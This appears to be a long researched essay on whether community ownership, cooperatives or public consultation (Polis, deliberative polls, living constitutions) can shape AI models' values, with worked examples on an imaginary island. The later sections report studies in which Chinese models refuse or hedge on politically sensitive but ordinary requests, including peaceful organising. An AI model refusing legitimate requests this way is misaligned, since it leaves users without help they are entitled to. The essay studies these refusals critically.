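Anyone who pays for a share can apply to join READ-COOP. With Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's claim to govern its data collectively, the community already exists. Indigenous data specialists drew up the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement an earlier set of principles for researchers on making data easy to find and reuse, which doesn't cover who decides how the data is used. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a dataset can be completely open and still violate a community's authority over it.

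Te Hiku Media puts this into practice in the far north of New Zealand. It began as a Māori radio station and belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes), so a Māori speaker has a stake in it by descent rather than by buying a share. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of labelled speech. This was enough to train a speech recogniser for a language that the big technology companies had largely ignored. Te Hiku has since built further speech tools with the help of a government research grant of about NZ$13 million. The state pays for much of the work this way, but it does not govern the data.

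Te Hiku holds the recordings as their guardian, not their owner, under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, the use must respect Māori values, and the benefits should go back to the people the data came from. Mozilla's Common Voice project also collects speech from volunteers, in many languages, but puts the recordings in the public domain for anyone to use.

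Under the licence, Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted the recordings, on the grounds that Māori should not have to buy back services built from their own language. But the licence covers only the recordings in Te Hiku's care, so it gives Te Hiku no power over Māori speech that others collect. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of audio labelled as Māori, which it had gathered from the internet. Te Hiku objected publicly.

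### Masakhane and African language licences

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. It started in 2019 and has no shares, so people join by taking part. Speakers, translators and programmers often co-author the resulting papers. Grants have paid for much of the data collection. Within about a year of starting, participants had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, many of which had none before.

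In this kind of community, the people who build a dataset decide what goes into it and choose its licence. This gives them real power, but contributing takes time and training, and the millions of other people who speak these languages have no formal part in the decisions.

An early Masakhane dataset, which labels the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in ten languages, has a non-commercial licence that lets anyone use it with credit, but not for profit. Such terms restrict a start-up in Lagos as much as a company in California, though only the Californian company can easily afford to collect its own data. To address this, a group led from the University of Pretoria has drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. It gives users in developing countries broad permission and asks those in richer countries to agree on some benefit for the community in return, such as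 payment or training.

This addresses Ostrom's second principle because it connects what people take with what they give. But to enforce it, a community would have to discover that a company had trained on its data, which is difficult when developers keep their training data secret, and then pay for lawyers.

### Control over data and a model's values

These three bodies mainly govern who may use data, for what purpose and for whose benefit, and none is known for writing a chatbot's constitution. People who say that Te Hiku builds AI on Māori values are mostly referring to how it treats the recordings. Transkribus and Te Hiku's tools transcribe and don't give advice, so they can't show whether community ownership changes a model's values.

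Communities may want to control how their data is used, whether or not this changes a model's values. If Māori speakers want their recordings kept out of products they disapprove of, a licence that does this achieves their aim. But it falls short for anyone who hopes community ownership will produce an assistant with the community's priorities. On the imaginary island of Tamsey, for example, families might form a cooperative to hold recordings of their family meetings and refuse to license them to an overseas recruitment agency. The nurse whose father has had a stroke would still get advice from a model whose values somebody else had set.

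A community that controls its data could also gain control over a model's values by doing some of the training, which is compatible with the commons argument. The Tamsey cooperative, for example, could take a released base model and train it on example answers that reflect how islanders weigh work against family.

Without that step, a community that refuses to license its text keeps authority over it but gives up any influence the text might have had on widely used models. Selling the text brings in money and perhaps a little influence. In *The Other AI* (2026), Andi, a member of the technology cooperative Hypha, suggests that large farming cooperatives could sell their data to AI companies and share the proceeds among members. That might be fairer than the deal most people get for their data now, but the buyer would still decide how the model behaves unless the contract gave the sellers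 a say in its training.

### The objection from scale

Few communities have built any AI, and even fewer have built a large general model. Terras and colleagues searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use. BigScience's volunteers trained a large language model, but they used a publicly funded French supercomputer. Andi went to a conference on cooperative AI in late 2025 to look for more examples and left wanting to see more actual experiments.

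Funding is the main obstacle, since a cooperative cannot offer investors the prospect of huge profits. READ-COOP avoided this problem because public grants had already paid for its technology. Data cooperatives also have to deal with privacy law and incompatible systems, according to Andi, and with people who are willing to give up their data for free email.

The cooperative movement replies that no single cooperative has to do everything. Trebor Scholz, a leading advocate of cooperatively owned online platforms, proposes a "Solidarity Stack", in which cooperative data centres, AI cooperatives and small language models share infrastructure but stay under local control. This resembles Ostrom's eighth principle. Andi adds a precedent from the rural United States, where electricity companies in the 1930s saw little profit in connecting farms. A federal law of 1936 helped communities build their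 own grids, and 831 cooperatives distributed electricity to 42 million people in 2023.

The precedent does show that cooperatives can run expensive infrastructure at scale when a government helps them start. But the farms had no other supplier, whereas AI companies already offer their assistants to almost everyone, often for free. Electricity is also much the same whoever generates it, while a cooperative that distributed another developer's language model would pass on that developer's values. The comparison works better for languages that companies neglect, as Te Hiku's history suggests.

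Terras and colleagues make the more modest claim that an AI cooperative can succeed if it has a well-defined community, a shared need that nobody else is meeting, enough money and labour, and people willing to organise. They admit that few projects will meet all these conditions and that READ-COOP may be an outlier.

Even a cooperative in a narrow field may face competition from general-purpose models. In 2025 Terras and colleagues judged that these models could not yet match Transkribus for the quality or quantity of historical handwriting they could read. READ-COOP's board had the question of how to respond to them on its agenda by the time of *State of Transkribus*, the opening session of the cooperative's 2026 user conference. If general-purpose models become good enough and cheap enough, members will have to decide how much they value having a vote in the cooperative.

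## The case for asking the public how a model should behave

Most people who use AI talk to an assistant from one of a few large companies. Neither a national model nor a cooperative gives them a say in how that assistant behaves, and the companies are unlikely to give up ownership. Some reformers therefore propose that the companies keep ownership but let a defined public, such as the adults of one country, write or revise the principles used to train the model.

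The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organises such exercises, argues in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that AI labs should not be the only ones to decide how these systems develop. Its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, argues that American politics is too polarised for any group of experts to define a politically unbiased model to the satisfaction of all sides, so a democratic process has to do it. This is an argument about legitimacy, since the public's definition might be no better than the experts', but people who disliked it would have more reason to accept it.

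Asking people also costs little compared with training a model, and a constitution gives developers an obvious place to put the answers. Beltoft and colleagues point out that people can read, quote and argue with a written constitution, whereas preference data leaves a model's values unstated.

In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked the public how a model should behave, and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants paid outside teams to develop methods for doing this. The weakness is that a company can choose whether to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers. A contract or a law could oblige it to adopt the result, so the case for asking the public doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, but companies have kept the final decision in the exercises they have run so far. What the public can tell a developer also depends heavily on how it is asked.

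### Polis

Polis is open-source software for collecting opinions from large groups. It became well known in Taiwan, where the government used it to work out how to regulate Uber. Anthropic used it with about 1,000 American adults. Participants see one short statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to one another.

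The software then looks for groups of people who vote alike and for statements that all the groups support. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation, which works like this:

1. The software makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Few people see every statement, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven.
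2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the flat plane that lies closest to all the points, and the software places everyone on it. The filled gaps pull people who voted rarely towards the centre, so it moves them back out by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out.
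3. It sorts the points into opinion groups by *k*-means clustering. This method places *k* centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones.
4. For each group *g* and statement *s*, it estimates the chance that a member would agree. If A members agreed out of N who voted, the estimate is (A + 1)/(N + 2), which starts at one half when nobody has voted.
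5. It multiplies these estimates together to get the statement's group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over all groups g

Suppose 1,000 people on the imaginary island of Tamsey vote on statements about how a chatbot should give advice, and the software finds a group of 800 and a group of 200. In the larger group, 95% agree that the chatbot should remind people of their duties to their parents, but only 30% agree in the smaller group, which includes many islanders who have worked abroad. In both groups, 78% support having the chatbot ask what the family has already agreed.

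The statement about duties would win an ordinary vote, with 820 supporters to the other statement's 780. But its group-aware consensus is only 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, while the other statement's is 0.78 × 0.78, or about 0.61. (With this many votes, the added 1 and 2 make almost no difference.) The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind the software, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that the measure is meant to let even one small group united against a statement stop it from scoring highly.

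That protection covers only the groups the software finds. Suppose the 1,000 islanders include 50 members of a religious minority, with 40 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller. All 50 reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Support is 95% in each group, and the statement gets an excellent score of 0.90. If the software had put the 50 in a group of their own, the score would have been about 0.02.

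Small minorities probably often go unnoticed. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that about three-quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had only two. The software cannot report more than five groups. The number also depends partly on timing, because each calculation starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Gelauff does not claim the new numbers are more correct, but a minority's veto shouldn't depend on the order in which people voted.

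Grossi (2026) raises two further objections in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. Filling the gaps attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and *k*-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from their views.

Even when the groups are right, multiplying their levels of support can favour a statement that most of the larger group did not support, although the measure is meant to find common ground. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60 of 100 voters support a statement and the voters are split into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agree, the statement scores 0.36. If all 30 members of the smaller group agree but only 30 of the other 70 do, it scores 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this by using the lowest level of support in any group.

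To avoid relying on a single set of groups, Blair and colleagues treat every statement as dividing people into those who agree and those who don't. They score each proposal across all these divisions and average the scores. This should give some weight to a minority that stands out on only a few issues, though averaging over hundreds of statements could still leave it with very little influence.

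The organisers of a Polis conversation and the software itself also influence the result. In Gelauff's collection, organisers typically wrote 23 statements before voting began. Overall, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. Polis does not tell participants whether organisers rejected their statement. For most of its recent history, the software has also given popular statements more weight when choosing which to show. After 30 votes on each, a statement everyone agreed with had 961 times the weight of one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal.

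Polis is good at collecting quick reactions from a lot of people. In a typical first visit, a participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and few came back. Polis does not collect people's reasons, except when someone includes one in a statement, and its votes don't show whether an opinion is firm or passing.

It also tends to favor statements that nobody objects to. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant, and proposes giving more weight to the issues that matter in a discussion. This is a serious problem for a model's constitution. "The chatbot should be honest" would score close to 1 on Tamsey but wouldn't help decide what the chatbot should tell the nurse whose father has had a stroke. Groups are most likely to split on hard cases like hers, where a model's values matter most.

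### Deliberative polls and assemblies

Ordinary polls also have the problem of capturing quick reactions. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, describes polls as giving only a broad indication of what people might think of a proposal. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public, gives them information and time to talk, and then surveys them again. A citizens' assembly works similarly but usually ends with joint recommendations instead of private questionnaires.

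Meta has run the largest deliberative polls on AI, together with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one from October 2023 about how chatbots should behave. The polling firm YouGov surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,545 of them then took part in a weekend of online discussion. They read background material with arguments for and against 38 proposals and discussed the proposals in small groups on a video platform that managed the speaking queue automatically. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts. At the end, participants answered the survey again, as did a control group of 1,108 people who had not deliberated. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of other events that month.

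Some opinions changed a lot. The share of American participants who wanted chatbots to say in every reply that they were bots fell from 34% before the weekend to 19% afterwards. In Spain it fell from 22% to 6%, while support for occasional reminders rose. Presumably many people had not thought about how tiresome the constant warning would be. Participants in all four countries also had a better opinion of AI afterwards. That could be because they had learned more about it, or because of how it was presented at the event, although an outside advisory committee had checked the material.

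Several proposals dealt with whose perspective a chatbot should use. These are the shares in favour after deliberation:

| A chatbot should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cite local media and national organisations, even against its maker's values | 62% | 71% | 75% | 64% |
| use national organisations' perspectives, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
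| use national organisations' perspectives, whatever their record on these matters | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| use international organisations' perspectives, even against local ones | 62% | 63% | 55% | 55% |
| use perspectives from the country where its maker created it | 77% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

The top row is good evidence that people want local guidance to count for more than a company's values, and the next two rows suggest that they want human rights as a limit. But majorities in every country also supported letting international perspectives override local ones. Participants rated each proposal separately, so a developer can't use the results to choose between two popular proposals that conflict. The proposals also concern which sources a chatbot should use, and a source such as a Tamsey newspaper may not address whether the nurse should go.

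Meta chose the four countries and the general subject, and it decides what to do with the results. Meta's overview of the forums says the findings inform its products and policies. The product change it names is a tool that detects speech in virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse. A forum in October 2024 asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined a forum of 503 people in India and the United States. Involving more companies spreads the results more widely but gives participants no more power.

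Taiwan's digital ministry has come closer to a binding result with what it calls alignment assemblies. In March 2024 it texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 of the people who volunteered. They spent a day online, in groups of about ten, discussing how to deal with fake and fraudulent content, including scam adverts that use AI-made images of celebrities. The participants favoured making platforms verify their advertisers and share responsibility for victims' losses, and that summer parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included both kinds of measure. The assembly could only advise, but the government could compel companies to act. However, the participants discussed what platforms publish, not how a model should answer.

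Deliberation gives developers considered opinions and some of the reasons behind them. But it is slow and expensive, and it can cover only a few dozen proposals, which someone has to choose in advance. In Polis, participants who think the organisers have missed an important issue can at least submit a statement about it.

### Ranking answers

People may find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to judge an abstract principle. In a ranking exercise, they read a request and several possible answers, then put the answers in order. OpenAI used this approach in a 2025 survey. On Tamsey, islanders could compare the two replies to the nurse, one telling her to put her career first and the other asking who would look after her father. Their choices would show how they weigh career against family, which asking them whether "the chatbot should be honest" would not.

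In a related method, people rank principles. All Our Ideas, an online tool, shows participants two statements at a time, and they choose the one they prefer. Small and colleagues think it suits ideas that most people support but would rank differently. A speech in the archive of PDIS, a digital innovation unit in Taiwan's government, describes an assembly, held with OpenAI, that used the tool to prioritize competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness. The exercise had Taiwanese support, but its 1,000 participants were in the United States.

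Rankings can go straight into training, but the usual way of doing this ignores groups. A reward model learns a score *r* for each answer so that the chance of people preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If 95% of the 800 islanders and 30% of the 200 prefer answer *a*, then 82% prefer it overall, and the model learns to score it about 1.5 points higher than *b*. That score doesn't show that most of the smaller group preferred *b*. Group-aware consensus is meant to catch this kind of split. Developers could calculate it for answers as well as statements, but they would have to record who gave each ranking.

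A ranking also leaves out people's reasons, unless the organisers ask for them. An islander might prefer the second reply because it respects her family or because it is less bossy. Someone has to guess her reason before turning the ranking into a written rule.

### Living constitutions

Polis, forums and rankings all produce a result at one moment, and all of them have trouble with lasting disagreement. Beltoft and colleagues' proposal, the Danish scheme for a constitution that citizens keep revising, tries to deal with both problems. They wrote it for sovereign models, though a private company could use much of it. They want a constitution to be:

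- *Iterative*: a set procedure leads from one version to the next, and nobody makes silent edits.
- *Modular*: it has separate sections, so that people can revise or reuse one without reopening the rest.
- *Justifiable*: each statement gives the source or reasoning behind it.
- *Positional*: it says who wrote it and for whom.
- *Legitimate*: representatives of everyone it affects take part in writing it. This follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if all those affected could agree to it in free discussion.

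Citizens propose provisions and challenge existing ones. A deliberative body, ideally a joint committee of developers and citizens, makes the decisions. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that citizens' input alone would mostly count as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, so they want the committee to have real authority.

The committee marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. On Tamsey, a rule against deceiving users would be settled. The constitution might leave underdetermined which country's privacy law applies to an islander working overseas, since that depends on where and how she uses the chatbot. The statement about duties to parents is a good candidate for contested status, but whoever proposes this has to show three things:

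- The disagreement persists after informed discussion.
- It belongs to a recognisable group, such as islanders who have worked abroad, and not just to scattered individuals.
- It is about values. If islanders disagree only about whether money sent home covers the cost of a carer, they can look up the figures.

The committee writes both the main version and the minority's, because separate drafters might write the minority version badly. It then reviews contested provisions at fixed intervals. A provision can become settled if the disagreement fades, and a minority version can replace the main one.

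In a one-off vote, the statement about duties would pass with 82%, and the constitution would not mention that most of the smaller group had opposed it. Opponents would have to start again the next time the question came up. Ranking by group-aware consensus would probably replace the statement with the milder one about asking what the family has agreed, so the majority would lose a rule it strongly supported. A living constitution would keep the majority's wording and print the alternative beside it. It would also let the religious minority of 50 be heard without forming a cluster on a map, provided it can persuade the committee.

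A vote does have advantages. It counts everyone's voice equally, is quick, and gives developers a clear instruction, which a contested provision does not. Most islanders will also never read the minority's version.

A living constitution also takes a lot of work. In Beltoft and colleagues' simulation, 1,000 citizens sent proposals and challenges to a committee of 50 that could handle 20 items a round. Even when every citizen acted in good faith, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and almost a quarter of the harmless proposals were never added to the constitution.

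In the simulation, the well-intentioned members who kept the constitution safe were the model's developers, who were assumed to be honest. When developers held half the seats, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. When they held three-quarters, it was safe however many citizens acted in bad faith, but Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that citizens then had less power. Every provision in the simulation also had a correct label, harmful or harmless, which the committee had to discover. A question such as whether the eldest child should stay near ageing parents has no such label, and developers have no special claim to know the answer.

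## The case that local governance changes little, or changes the wrong things

Sceptics question an assumption behind both community ownership and public input, that a community with enough say over a model could bring its values closer to the community's own. They point out that most local models inherit their values from foreign ones, and that developers consult the public without giving up any power. They also suspect that a global model would give local advice if someone just asked for it. And they worry that local control, if it does work, will mainly serve governments and majorities.

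### Inherited values

Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that most of the "national" and "sovereign" models developers announce every month are foreign models with some local data added. Whoever adapts a model this way inherits its knowledge, its way of splitting text into tokens, its associations and opinions, its licence, and anything hidden in it, such as memorised text. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that builds its own language models, and so has a commercial reason to criticise adapted ones. The paper measures only the number of tokens, which is the first cost a user meets, and none of the eight tests it recommends to buyers would reveal a model's values.

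Its description of the market seems accurate, though. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*, reports on a count of 1,845 adapted models that Korean accounts published on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first eight months of 2026. About 49% were based on Chinese models, up from 1% in 2023, and only 15% on Korean ones. Worldwide, 39% of the adapted models on the site in the first half of 2025 started from Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. Many of these are probably small experiments, but larger projects also use Chinese models. SEA-LION now starts mostly from Qwen, and South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its sovereign AI programme for using Qwen components.

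Inherited values can also survive a lot of further training. Christian and colleagues traced the leanings of reward models to their base models and tested whether more preference data would remove those leanings. They trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical data. In one run, the gap narrowed early on and then stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two close together, and even then, one built on Qwen still differed from both. On the imaginary island of Tamsey, 1,000 people would each have to judge 100 pairs of answers to supply that many comparisons.

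A charter of a few pages provides less material, and its effect depends on how a judge model interprets it. Even the Apertus team, which trained its base model from scratch, used a judge model that others had built.

Training a model from scratch may not be enough to give it local values either. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two value surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Models from both countries answered more like Americans, although Chinese content rules require socialist values. On questions such as whether divorce or euthanasia is justifiable, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Perhaps the developers all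 trained their models on much the same web text.

The other survey, on moral foundations, is weaker evidence because the average Chinese answers were themselves slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. There is also some contrary evidence. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, cite a study in which Chinese and American models did lean somewhat towards their home cultures.

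The best reply to the inheritance argument is that developers can change inherited behaviour by training against it directly. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 models in Chinese. The Chinese models refused or hedged on 41% of the questions, the Western models on 6%, and four models that Japanese companies had adapted from Qwen on 12%. Most, but not all, of the reticence had gone from the adapted models. The study detected refusals and hedging by looking for stock phrases, so it would miss a fluent answer that repeated the official line. In *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, Ito and Takaguchi later used an LLM judge to look for subtler evasion, and found that several Southeast Asian versions of Qwen followed official Chinese narratives less closely than Qwen did.

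Evidence is mixed on whether distillation, the technique behind the May 2026 SEA-LION, passes on a model's censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 inherited its censorship. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the censorship did not carry over when the company CTGT trained a model on a newer DeepSeek model's answers. CTGT compared only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1's censorship can be removed, but not easily. Developers have reduced R1's refusals by training it on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the model kept its ability to reason.

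Direct training can also change other values. To shift a model's stances, Bhatia and colleagues had another model generate opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. That is fewer than ten prompts for each of 1,000 islanders, and far fewer in total than the 100,000 ordinary comparisons, although the two studies measured different things. The training method that worked was also better at strengthening the model's existing leanings than at reversing them.

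A local project can therefore change much of what it inherits, but the people running it have to know what to change. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that developers who build on DeepSeek may pass its restrictions on to their users without anyone noticing. It is easy to test whether a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests, but a tendency to put career before family would be harder to spot unless someone compared the model's advice with what islanders would say.

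### Participation without power

What a model inherits from pretraining would limit a community even if it had full control over post-training, and most public input processes offer much less control than that. Critics call it participation-washing when an exercise makes a developer look accountable without reducing the developer's power. In 2020, Sloane and colleagues distinguished participation as work, such as supplying training data without pay, from participation as consultation and as justice. Participation as justice means a long-term relationship in which communities help decide whether to build a system at all. In 2022, Birhane and colleagues added other tests, including how long participation lasts and whether the participants benefit.

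By these standards, voting on a list of principles for a few days is consultation, because the developer chooses the question, the participants and what to do with the answers. Suresh and colleagues give an example from Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic kept the principles with high agreement and left out more controversial ones, such as whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. The nurse on Tamsey faces much the same question when she decides whether to leave her father.

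Suresh and colleagues think companies have little incentive to share decisions with the people their products might harm. Firms exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, and they deny liability for what other people do with their products. A community board could also criticise the company in public or attract regulators' attention.

The other obstacle is that a general-purpose model is for everyone. A schoolteacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" should matter more than "conveying clear intentions" in every use of a model. Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a *participatory ceiling*, a limit on how far an affected community can shape a model built for almost any purpose. Corporate control makes this limit worse, but if Suresh and colleagues are right, public ownership would not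 remove it, because a government or university that builds a general-purpose model also has to work far from where people will use it.

One proposal is to move participation closer to where people use AI. Nonprofits, unions or local governments could run shared data, adapted models and rules for one field, such as healthcare or journalism. People affected by a particular tool in that field would help design it and could refuse it. In a hypothetical medical example, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents to improve a program that transcribes appointments, and each clinic's staff and patients decide whether to use it.

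On Tamsey, a nurses' union could run a careers adviser and discuss real cases with its members. The members would understand their decisions much better than people who vote on principles for a general chatbot. But Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the biases of the model it is built on, so the union would have real authority over only part of the adviser's behaviour.

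Defenders of consultation can also point out that participants don't need power to have an effect. If a company adopted every principle the public proposed, the participants would still be advisers, but the model might answer quite differently. Researchers can test whether this has happened. Even if it has, that would not fully answer the critics, who object that the company could ignore the public next time and still present the model as the public's choice.

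### Asking a global model for local advice

Chau, who thinks a country can keep its sovereignty while using foreign models, recommends instructions as the cheapest way to control them. This suggests that islanders gain little by training a weaker local model if giving the best global model a page about Tamsey's customs is enough to get good advice.

Personal settings might work even better, because values differ within a community. If the nurse is one of the islanders who put career first, a model with the island's typical values would suit her less well than a global model that followed her stated preferences.

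Prompts help less than they would have to for this argument to hold. Haslett and colleagues told models that they were Chinese or American nationals and gave them the surveys in both languages. On the questions about divorce and similar matters, matching the language to the people being compared raised the similarity score by only about 0.04, as did matching the stated nationality. Plum and colleagues review older studies in which models could identify differences in values between countries but often didn't adjust their advice to fit. In one test of social norms, the best model was right about 82% of the time even when the prompt stated the norm, compared with about 95% for people.

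These tests probably underrate what a good prompt can do now. The one-sentence instruction in Haslett and colleagues' study gave a nationality but no information about how people of that nationality weigh values against each other. The best model in the norms test, Mistral-7B, was small even for its time. A prompt that describes in detail how islanders think about work and family might work much better on a model from late 2026.

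A stronger reply from supporters of local governance is that the provider still controls the default and the limits. If the nurse types her question without mentioning Tamsey or changing any settings, she gets whatever the provider considers normal advice. Limits can also override a prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupted or replaced answers on sensitive political topics. Users could word their questions more carefully but could not switch the filters off. The community also has to test its instructions again if the provider replaces the model.

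Islanders could gain some control over the default without training a model. A contract or a law could let them write the standing instructions for users on Tamsey and require the provider to warn them before it changes the model. If these instructions turn out to work well, islanders would have a good reason not to pay for a local model. They would still have reason to keep local governance, because someone has to write the instructions.

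### Local control and dissent

Whoever writes the prompt or trains the model may not speak for everyone. The clearest evidence of harm comes from China, where the government decides which political answers are acceptable. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS, cites a study that asked nine models 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time, and the Western ones at most 3%.

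*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examined what triggers refusals by giving ten models requests that were identical except for a political detail. Chinese models were more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They also refused more often when a request involved mobilising people, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Such a model would hinder loyal citizens who want to organise as well as dissidents. Restrictions trained into a model's weights are also present in every copy of the model, whereas a filter on a company's own service affects only that service.

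A democratic majority could do harm without any censorship. On Tamsey, 82% of islanders agree that a chatbot should remind people of their duties to their parents. Suppose an eldest daughter who wants to leave asks the chatbot for advice because she can't talk to anyone she knows. The chatbot repeats her neighbours' opinion, and a foreign assistant might have served her better. This should worry supporters of local governance more than a badly built model would, because the model is doing what the community wanted. But the case is hypothetical, though plausible, and evidence about authoritarian censorship is a poor guide to how a cooperative or a citizens' assembly would treat its minorities.

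The harm argument also conflicts with the inheritance argument, because a government that cannot change a model's values cannot use the model to entrench its own. The Chinese evidence suggests that both could be partly right, since Chinese models avoid politically sensitive subjects but answer value surveys more like Americans. Local governance may therefore be better at making a model avoid a topic than at giving it a community's priorities, such as how to weigh loyalty against fairness. This conclusion is tentative because it combines studies that used different tests on different models.

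Supporters reply that a foreign company's control also entrenches someone's values. Kostakis and Tympas (2025), in *AI as commons*, argue that an AI system's objectives reflect the priorities of whoever controls its data, computing and expertise. They see democratic data cooperatives as an alternative to both corporate control and state surveillance.

Using an American model does not necessarily protect people from a government's influence. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. One possible cause is censorship bias, a term used by Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. A model that learns from state-censored text may be less likely to reflect the views the censors removed,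 whoever trains it.

This reply shows that foreign models aren't neutral, but not that local control is safer for dissenters. That depends largely on whether they can use another model. The daughter can ask another chatbot if Tamsey's cooperative offers one among many, but not if the island's government blocks the others. In that case, a constitution that records the minority's view would help her only if the model's answers included that view.

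### What each side should expect to find

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* cautions that a developer's location is not evidence that its model represents the values of the people who live there. Public ownership and a well-run consultation are not evidence of this either. Researchers should find different results depending on whether ownership matters, asking the public is enough, or neither changes much.

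| Question | If ownership matters | If asking the public is enough | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Values:** Do models from the same base answer contested questions differently after local training? | Yes, where the community controls the training | Yes, where the public's principles differ from the company's | Very little |
| **Values:** Does a local model suit local people better than a global model with a detailed local prompt? | Yes, especially when users don't say where they live | Not if the public helped write the global model's principles | No |
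| **Participation:** Who takes part, and in what? | Members or citizens, in binding decisions | A cross-section of the public, in setting principles | A small group, on questions the developer chose |
| **Participation:** What happens to people who disagree with the majority? | They can vote, appeal or leave | The process finds principles they can accept | The model gives them the majority's or the government's view |
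| **Durability:** What happens when the public and the developer disagree? | The public's decision stands | The developer usually follows the public | The developer gets its way |
| **Durability:** What happens when the first grant runs out or a new model arrives? | The institution continues and keeps its powers | The developer consults the public again | The exercise ends, or a new base model brings different values |

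## What counts as a change in a model's values

Researchers can't observe a model's values directly, so they infer them by giving the model questionnaires or dilemmas, or by checking its answers against written rules. These methods can give different results for the same model, and some give different results when researchers reword the question. Researchers therefore need to know which differences count as a change before they can say whether local governance changes a model's values.

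### Value surveys

The easiest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. The World Values Survey includes questions on how important God is to the respondent and whether abortion is justifiable. Schwartz's questionnaire covers ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, and Hofstede's compares countries on six dimensions, such as individualism. People in many countries have answered the same questions, so researchers can work out whom a model most resembles. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), most such studies find, as Haslett and colleagues did, that models lean Western and that naming another country or using its language only partly corrects this.

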